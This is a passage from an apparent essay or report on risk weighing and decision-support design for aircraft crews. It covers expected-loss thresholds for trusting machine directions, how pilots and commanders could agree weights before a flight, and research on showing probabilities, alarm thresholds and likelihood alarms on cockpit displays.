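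But such a matrix is too coarse for choosing between actions in flight. Suppose a military fleet makes ten diversions a year like the one in the example. A 2% chance of an overrun means about one every five years, which is "remote" on the British scale. A 0.3% chance of a serious fault means about one every 33 years, which is "improbable". If an overrun would cause serious injuries and the fault would kill one or two of the crew, both risks are low on the matrix. If the fault grows and its probability doubles, its rating stays the same, even though the other airport is now better for the captain who uses a weight of 4. A designer would therefore have to supply numbers that the matrix does not contain.

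The matrix also doesn't determine whether a risk is tolerable. Under the British rules, the people responsible for a risk must first reduce it until reducing it further would require a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. They then compare the remaining risk with the expected benefit. A risk that is tolerable for an urgent operation may be intolerable for a less urgent one, and the ministry quotes Britain's Health and Safety Executive as saying "what is Tolerable may differ in peace or war". A fixed set of weights for all missions would conflict with this.

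### Who may change the risk in flight

Once a mission starts, the crew takes over much of the risk management. According to Bordenave (2024), in *Aircraft Commander*, the person in command of a US Air Force transport or tanker is responsible for accomplishing the mission safely, operating the aircraft, and the welfare of everyone on board. The Mobility Forum's *Appropriate Risk Management in the Flying Community* (2023) adds that crews who think a flight's risk is unjustified must say so themselves, and must not ask a senior officer to approve the flight in the hope that the officer will cancel it for them.

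The Department of the Air Force lets people make minor changes to a plan quickly. Significant changes may need approval from a higher authority, if one is available. When there is no time to ask, those carrying out the task may have to decide and answer for the decision themselves. The rules also allow exceptions to the normal approval levels when a delay could endanger lives or equipment. Global Strike Command requires its commanders to have a way to receive risk updates while an aircraft is en route.

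Anyone, whatever their rank, can interrupt a dangerous activity by calling "knock it off" or "time out". Everyone must then stop and make the situation safe, and no commander can overrule the call. The activity may resume after they have dealt with the concern. But only someone with the right authority can accept a higher level of risk.

An electronic crew member could follow the same pattern. It could direct a crew to break off an attack when the danger exceeds the level their commander accepted. If success now required more danger than that, it would present the options and their odds, and the crew would ask the commander or, if there was no time, decide for themselves. Stopping can also be dangerous, because the aircraft may have to fly back past the same missile sites, and an aircraft short of fuel cannot wait while people discuss what to do. Before directing the crew to stop, the system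 would have to compare the danger of stopping with the danger of continuing.

### A question left over from 1990

At the 1990 workshop, a discussion team asked how this kind of risk limit should apply to the machine's mistakes. Its members included Jeremy Clare, a designer from Cambridge Consultants, and Thomas Metzler, who later argued, with Seaman, that aircraft AI should give directions. In the proceedings that Taylor and Reising co-edited, the team wrote that both the pilot and the electronic crew member would make errors, so each should monitor for them. It wanted someone to define how a mission's objectives relate to the error levels "acceptable for the human and the machine".

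Nobody at the workshop answered this question. Another team suggested that an AI system need not be perfect and only has to perform "X times better than the all-human crew", but gave no value for X. Group 6's report four years later did not connect mission risk to an error rate either.

Expected loss gives at least the form of an answer. Let *h* be the probability that the pilot chooses wrongly without help and *e* the probability that the machine's direction is wrong. Let L be the loss from a wrong choice and T the loss from the extra time the pilot needs to choose alone. If the pilot would follow the direction without checking it, the direction is better when

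e × L < h × L + T

or, dividing by L,

e < h + T/L

The mission's objectives enter through T and L. In the invented cases below, the pilot chooses wrongly 5% of the time.

| Situation | Loss from a wrong choice (L) | Loss from delay (T) | Highest acceptable machine error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport flight with time to spare | 100 | 1 | 6% |
| Strike aircraft under missile threat | 100 | 20 | 25% |
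| The same threat, with civilians at risk from a wrong choice | 1,000 | 20 | 7% |

A machine is worth obeying only if it is at least as accurate as the pilot, unless delay is dangerous, in which case it can be worth obeying even if it makes more mistakes. No single value of X could therefore be right for every mission, or even for a whole flight, because a missile launch can move an aircraft from the first row to the second in a moment.

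The formula does not account for pilots catching some of the machine's errors, which would raise the acceptable error rate. It also treats every wrong choice as equally bad. Still, a commander who cannot judge a neural network's error rate could use the formula to contribute a more familiar judgment about how much a delay or a mistake would matter on this mission.

### Agreeing the weights before take-off

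The most serious objection to letting pilots do the weighing is that they do it inconsistently. In the two hypothetical flights, the pilots were inconsistent partly because they read the same signs differently, but framing and the desire to finish a nearly complete task could also change how much weight they give each consideration. Experience may not correct this. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* reports on a study in which pilots judged past decisions, such as landing in freezing rain without a report on braking conditions. They rated a decision as better and less risky if it had turned out well, and experienced pilots did so as much as novices. A pilot who lands safely after a poor decision may therefore become more willing to repeat it.

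Pilots and their organisations could instead agree the weights on the ground, when nobody is tired or about to land. The Pilot's Associate had a program in which pilots agreed the machine's authority before a mission, and a similar program could record how they weighed an overrun against a serious fault. Its developers expected squadrons or smaller groups of aircraft to adjust the system's tactics and displays more often than individual pilots would. They admitted that the programme's schedule and cost influenced this more than any principle did.

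An agreement of this kind makes decisions more consistent, but it can also repeat the same mistake across a fleet. If an airline gives too little weight to a serious fault, every one of its aircraft will fly on to the distant airport in the same circumstances. Individual captains would have made different choices, some of them better. The people setting the weights are also prone to outcome bias, so a year without accidents could persuade them that their weights were too cautious.

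Agreed weights can also go out of date during the flight. A commander may learn that the troops who needed air support have already withdrawn. Turning back would then do much less harm, but a system still using the weights set before takeoff would direct the crew to accept a risk that no longer served any purpose. The commander could radio a new value. If communications fail, the crew may know from other sources that the mission has changed, so they need to see the assumptions behind the system's direction.

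An airline or commander could more realistically agree a range than a single number. In the diversion example, the airline might decide that a serious fault is between 4 and 10 times as bad as an overrun and let each captain choose a value within those limits before the flight. The system would give a direction if every value in the range favoured the same airport by more than the likely error in the probabilities. Otherwise it would show both airports with their odds, and use the captain's own value to give a direction if time ran out. If that happened with a 0.3% risk of a serious fault on the way to B, a captain who had chosen 5 would hear "divert to B", and one who had chosen 8 would hear "divert to A".

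## How displays show options, directions and probabilities

A system that sometimes gives a direction and sometimes compares airports needs a display that can do both. A pilot can follow a single cue even in turbulence with an alarm sounding. To compare airports, the pilot has to find several figures and know what each one measures.

### What a direction needs

The most familiar directional display is the flight director, a pair of bars drawn over the instrument that shows the aircraft's pitch and bank. A computer works out the pitch and bank that will bring the aircraft to the selected course and altitude, and the pilot steers until the bars are centred. The red and green bands of a TCAS advisory work similarly. The pilot manoeuvres to move a needle out of the red and into the green. Both displays also show when the manoeuvre is sufficient, which a spoken "climb" does not. Neither shows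 the reason for the direction, and the flight-director bars look the same whether the selected course is right or wrong.

Mosier, Fischer and colleagues note in a 2017 NASA report, *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, that a command may produce a quick response without guaranteeing the best action. They also describe a case in which a cockpit issued too many instructions. In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged many other systems. For more than 90 minutes the crew worked through alerts on the central monitoring display, which often told them to repeat actions they had already completed. Each instruction may have suited its own fault, but the software could not judge the situation as a whole. The crew eventually set the list aside and worked out which systems still functioned,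 in effect replacing the command display with a status display of their own, and used that to plan a successful landing.

Section 25.1322 of both the US and European certification rules for large aeroplanes requires warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. According to *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026), speech suits a short order better than a commentary. Four professional pilots used a simulated assistant that carried out the checklist for an overheating engine and, in some runs, narrated its actions aloud. The pilots disliked the narration, mainly because it could mask other sounds and delay urgent tasks. Four pilots is a very small sample, but their objection is plausible in a cockpit where several systems already speak.

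### What a list of options needs

A pilot can compare options only if every row gives the same information in the same units. If one row gives the runway length and the next gives the wind, the pilot has to look up the missing figures. Longer lists also take much more work, because three airports make three pairs to compare and six make 15. That is a good reason to keep the list to three or four.

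The display should also show how long each option will stay open. Saunders and colleagues' assistant did something similar by showing a countdown of five to ten seconds before each action, during which the pilot could stop it. A diversion display could count down the minutes until each airport is out of reach. Pilots may misjudge this time without help. *Pilots' Conflict Detection with Imperfect Conflict Alerting System for the Cockpit Display* (Xu, Wickens and Rantanen, 2005) found that automated alerts helped some pilots predict how close another aircraft would come, but led to underestimates of the time left until its closest approach. A warning that doesn't show the time left could therefore rush a pilot who has time to compare options.

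Adding text to a display does not always slow pilots down. In *Cockpit Displays of Traffic Information and Pilot Bias in Time-to-Contact Judgments* (2014), pilots responded in 4.13 seconds with a data tag on the display and 4.50 seconds without one. With the tag, their confidence was also higher, at about 79 out of 100 compared with 72. The tag probably saved them some estimating.

Some information is best shown graphically. In *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions*, Vigeant-Langlois and Hansman report a web experiment that tested icing displays on 230 pilots. Every graphical display led to better routing decisions than the existing text, and displays with a side view did particularly well. This makes sense because a pilot can often leave icing by climbing or descending. For a diversion, a map could show where the airports are, and a table could list the probabilities.

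### Ways to show a probability

In the earlier diversion example, the aircraft had a 0.3% chance of developing a serious fault on the way to the distant airport. A display could express that in at least six ways:

| Format | On the screen | What the pilot cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.3% | How good the estimate is |
| Word | Unlikely | Whether it means 0.3% or 10% |
| Colour band | Amber | How close the risk is to the next band |
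| Range | 0.15% to 0.6% | Which part of the range is most likely |
| Frequency | 3 in 1,000 | How good the estimate is |
| Trend | 0.3%, rising | Whether the rise will continue |

Words are quick to read, but each pilot has to decide what they mean. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, gives the example of a Rockwell Collins system that labelled some storm cells "possibly hazardous". One pilot might fly near such a cell and another might go well around it.

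Parmar cites an experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people made more mistakes with wind forecasts given as "9 in 10" than as "90%", although psychologists had long believed that people understand frequencies better than percentages. That result may not extend to very small risks, where a reader can easily miss a decimal point in a percentage. If a display uses frequencies, it should keep the same denominator throughout, because "3 in 1,000" and "20 in 1,000" are easier to compare than "1 in 333" and "1 in 50".

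Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested an aid that showed its confidence as both a number and a colour. Their 41 students looked at simulated radar images for one second each and judged whether a target was hidden there. The aid then gave its confidence as 75% on a red bar, 50% on an orange one or 25% on a yellow one. Targets were present at those rates. With clear images, the students followed the figures closely, reporting a target in 77%, 52% and 34% of trials.

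Spain and Bliss also found a drawback. At 75% confidence, the students reported a target in 63% of the empty images, compared with 26% at 25% confidence. But only six of the 24 images were empty at the higher level, against 18 at the lower one, so the students made about four false reports at 75% confidence and five at 25%. Someone who correctly believes that a target is likely should need less evidence to report one. More worryingly, when the images were blurred, students agreed more often with an aid described as advanced than with one described as obsolete, although both showed the same percentages.

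Under the certification rules, red in a cockpit means a warning, which needs an immediate response, and amber or yellow means a caution, which needs immediate awareness and a later response. The rules also limit other uses of these colours. A red bar that means "75% likely" therefore conflicts with a red light that means "act now". A pilot can also take a colour as a judgement, as with the slightly wet runway at Berlin that a diversion assistant highlighted in red.

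A range is useful when the decision depends on where in the range the true figure lies. In the diversion example, the captains' weights mattered only when the en route risk was between 0.2% and 0.5%. A range of 0.15% to 0.6% extends past both limits, so the pilot can see that better information could settle the choice. A trend helps the pilot decide whether to keep believing an earlier answer, as it did for the instructor pilots with the icing aid.

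### Percentages beside a weather radar image

The most detailed test of a plain percentage comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision*, Parmar and Thomas (2020) showed 324 students NEXRAD images with flight paths drawn on them. The students judged whether a route would come within 20 nautical miles of dangerous weather in the next 45 minutes, or which of two routes was safe, and then rated their confidence. One group saw only the radar images. Three other groups also saw a percentage beside each route, for example 89% for one and 29% for the other.

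The percentage covered the whole 45 minutes because people are poor at adding up repeated risks. If a flight has a 2% chance of meeting a storm in each of nine five-minute stretches, and the stretches are independent, the chance of meeting one at least once is

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17

or 17%. Real storm cells move together, so the stretches are not independent and even this formula fails. A weather model has to do the calculation.

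Parmar and Thomas measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. A student who was 80% confident scored 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. A *skill score* then gives the improvement over a reference group, here the students with radar alone:

skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ reference score)

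| Accuracy of the percentage | Tool's Brier score | Students' Brier score | Students' skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No percentage shown | none | 0.24 | reference |
| About what forecasters can achieve now | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Achievable in the near future | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Beyond foreseeable technology | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Students with radar alone did barely better than guessing. The tool's percentages helped, but only a little at today's accuracy. The students scored worse than the tool at every accuracy level. On the single-route questions, a student who simply adopted the tool's percentage would have matched its score, so the students' own reading of the radar made their results worse. A pilot who can see the storm through the windscreen has more information to add than the students did.

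A good Brier score does not guarantee good calibration. Parmar and Thomas created the percentages from the known outcomes. Half of the routes met a storm, and they report that the middle tool showed about 70% on average for those routes. A calibrated tool with the same Brier score would have averaged 82%, so this one was underconfident. Students received feedback, so they could learn that 70% meant "almost certainly". The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to use a percentage, but not that they will read a calibrated one correctly the first time they see one.

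The group with the best tool improved with practice, from a score of 0.18 in training to 0.12 in the test. The students' stated trust was a poorer guide to whether they used the figures, because it stayed near neutral even when they were clearly using them. Parmar also tried to recruit pilots online, but only 21 of the roughly 315 people who opened the link took part. Only two of them were in the radar-only group, so the results cannot establish how pilots would respond.

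### One diversion in four forms

Suppose the diversion example gains a third airport, C, which lies between the other two in both distance and runway length. These figures are invented, as before:

| Airport | Chance of an overrun | Chance of a serious fault on the way | Stays open for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | negligible | 4 minutes |
| B | negligible | 0.3% | 25 minutes |
| C | 0.8% | 0.15% | 12 minutes |

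If a serious fault is ten times as bad as an overrun, the expected losses are 0.020 for A, 0.023 for C and 0.030 for B. A display can show the pilot this result in four forms. The reading times are for a single reading at about four words or figures a second and exclude thinking time.

| Form | On the screen | What it hides | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Divert to A | The alternatives, the odds and the weights | 1 second |
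| Ranked list | 1. A, 2. C, 3. B | The size of the gaps, and the weights | 1–2 seconds |
| Unranked table with odds | The table of airports above | Which airport the system would choose | 6–8 seconds |
| Direction with confidence and best alternative | Divert to A, 60% sure, otherwise C | The odds and the weights | 2 seconds |

With a weight of 4 instead of 10, the ranked list would reverse to B, C, A. The pilot can't tell this from the list. C is second at both weights and first at weights between about 5.3 and 8. Only the table would let a captain notice that C is a reasonable compromise, and the captain would have to do some mental arithmetic as well as read it.

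The fourth form seems the best compromise for a decision that must be made in a few seconds. The 60% is the probability that A has the lowest expected loss, allowing for errors in the system's estimates. But the word "sure" could easily lead a pilot to read it as a 60% chance of landing safely, when the chance of avoiding an overrun at A is 98%. "A is best: 60%" is about as short and harder to misread.

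### What a threshold already decides

A display that turns a probability into a caution needs a threshold, and choosing one means choosing between missed events and false alarms. If a missed event costs M and a false alarm costs F, an alert is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

At the alert threshold p, the expected harm from a missed event, pM, equals the expected harm from a false alarm, (1 − p)F, so M/F = (1 − p)/p. A designer who sets the caution threshold at 5% therefore treats a missed event as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who sets it at 50% treats them as equally bad. This assumes that the crew responds to every alert and that the response prevents the harm.

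Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, show what moving the threshold does. Student pilots kept a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while a display warned them of aircraft that would pass too close. These are the results for the simple on-or-off alert:

| Threshold | Conflicts detected | Conflicts missed | False alerts |
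|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 10 | 10 |
| Low | 42 | 4 | 16 |

Each extra conflict detected came with one extra false alert. That ratio is very good, and it was possible because more than half of the aircraft posed real conflicts. When events are rare, even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, simulated an engine monitor that checked for a fault every second for half an hour. It was far better at telling faults from normal running than Wickens and Colcombe's system, but a fault was present only 1% of the time. It detected all 18 faults and gave 82 false alarms.

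Pilots discount an alarm that is often false, which undoes some of the benefit of a low threshold. The effect on their other work is less clear. Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but tracked better, presumably because they could ignore the traffic while the alert was silent. In the four experiments in Colcombe's dissertation, which used a similar display, pilots' tracking and memory were worse when false alarms were more common. Fewer misses let pilots attend to other work, but more alerts interrupt them, so the net effect may depend on the details of the task.

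The certification rules require designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, but they do not set a probability at which a caution should appear. They define alert levels by how urgently the crew must act. The manufacturer has to choose the probability, and the crew will usually see only the colour of the alert.

### Alarms with more than two levels

A *likelihood alarm* has at least two alert levels, so it can separate "possibly a fault" from "probably a fault". Bustamante and Bliss built one from the same 100 engine alarms. Of these, 84 were low-level, of which four were real, and 16 were high-level, of which 14 were real. Thirty students used both versions while doing two other tasks, and answered an alarm by checking the engine readings.

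| | One alert level | Two alert levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults checked | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms checked | 54% | 27% |

With one alarm level, the students checked real and false alarms at nearly the same rate because the two looked identical. The second level helped most when they were busy. But if they could not tell real from false alarms within a level, these figures imply that they checked about 96% of the high-level alarms and only 25% of the low-level ones, and so left unchecked about three in four of the real faults that began as low-level alarms.

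*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, compared alarm systems with one, two and three alert levels. In the study, 44 students did arithmetic while monitoring containers in a simulated chemical plant, and they could not check an alarm before acting on it. Each system gave 68 alerts.

| Alert levels | Alerts at each level, with the share that were real | Alerts answered |
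|---|---|---|
| One | 68 (43%) | 38 |
| Two | 16 (88%), 52 (29%) | 16, 12 |
| Three | 16 (88%), 18 (50%), 34 (18%) | 16, 12, 1 |

The extra levels cut unnecessary repairs but did not significantly reduce missed faults. This may be because students lost two points for either mistake, so they had no reason to repair a container that was probably fine. Bustamante and Bliss deducted three points for ignoring a real alarm and one for checking a false alarm, which is closer to flying.

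Students with three alert levels treated the lowest almost as if there were no alert, so they may have been using the system as a simple alarm with a stricter threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this idea in *Do we really need more stages?* Three alert levels and a single strict level both helped people separate real alarms from false ones. The strict alarm itself missed more events than the others, but people using it missed the fewest, presumably because they took it more seriously when it sounded.

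Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle alert level. In their first experiment, 12 pilots responded faster with it when the tracking task was easy but more slowly when it was hard. Colcombe found that likelihood alerts did not offset the harm from a low alert threshold. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* found that likelihood alarms were no better than ordinary alarms when checking became harder.

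People also use likelihoods inefficiently. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of people answer alarms roughly as often as they expect them to be real. Suppose 80% of alarms are real, nobody can check which, and answering a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a real one. Answering every alarm is then right 80% of the time, while answering a random 80% of them is right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

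A likelihood alarm in a cockpit would also have to avoid using the certified colours to show likelihood. A possible engine fire is more urgent than a confirmed cabin light failure, so showing "possible" in yellow and "confirmed" in red could mislead the crew. It would be safer to colour the alert by urgency and state the likelihood separately, if the crew needs it.

### Missing data and near ties

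*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army research paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, distinguishes incomplete, inconsistent and inaccurate data, among other categories, instead of reporting one overall uncertainty. This would help a pilot because each kind of fault has a different remedy.

Suppose nobody knows whether the runway at C is wet. The overrun risk is 1% if it is dry and 6% if it is wet, and the two are equally likely. A display that averages them shows 3.5%, which is wrong in either case. "1% dry, 6% wet, surface unknown" takes longer to read, but it shows the pilot that the runway's condition needs checking. C should also keep its place in the list until the surface is known. If it dropped to the bottom, the pilot might think the system had found something wrong with it.

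Near ties need similar care. The gap between A and C in the example is 0.003, much smaller than the likely error in the estimates. A list that re-sorted itself with every small update could keep swapping A and C, and a pilot who glanced at it twice could conclude that something important had changed. The designers of ACAS X penalised reversals for a similar reason. A diversion list could keep its order until the gap passes a set margin, and mark the top two as equal until then. It should also show that A closes in four minutes, because the choice between two equal options may depend on which will still be available later.

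### How much explanation a pilot can use

When pilots tested NASA's diversion planner under time pressure, a risk rating changed how they searched, but adding reasons made little further difference. This suggests showing the rating all the time and keeping most of the reasons one touch away. Mosier and colleagues make a related distinction between information the system "pushes" to the pilot and information the pilot "pulls" from it, and they suggest pushing changes in the situation, such as worsening weather.

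More guidance can also hinder decisions. Mosier and colleagues describe an experiment by Endsley and Kaber that used a simulated control task. Automated advice on which action to choose hindered people's decisions or made them second-guess themselves, but help with carrying out the chosen action improved performance.

The most useful line of explanation may be one that states what would change the answer. In the example, A stays ahead of C unless A's overrun risk rises above 2.3%. The display could say "A, unless braking is worse than reported". A captain who has just heard another crew complain about the braking at A would know at once that the direction is in doubt. None of these experiments tested such a line, but it is short enough to read on an approach, and it prompts the pilot to use knowledge that the machine may lack.
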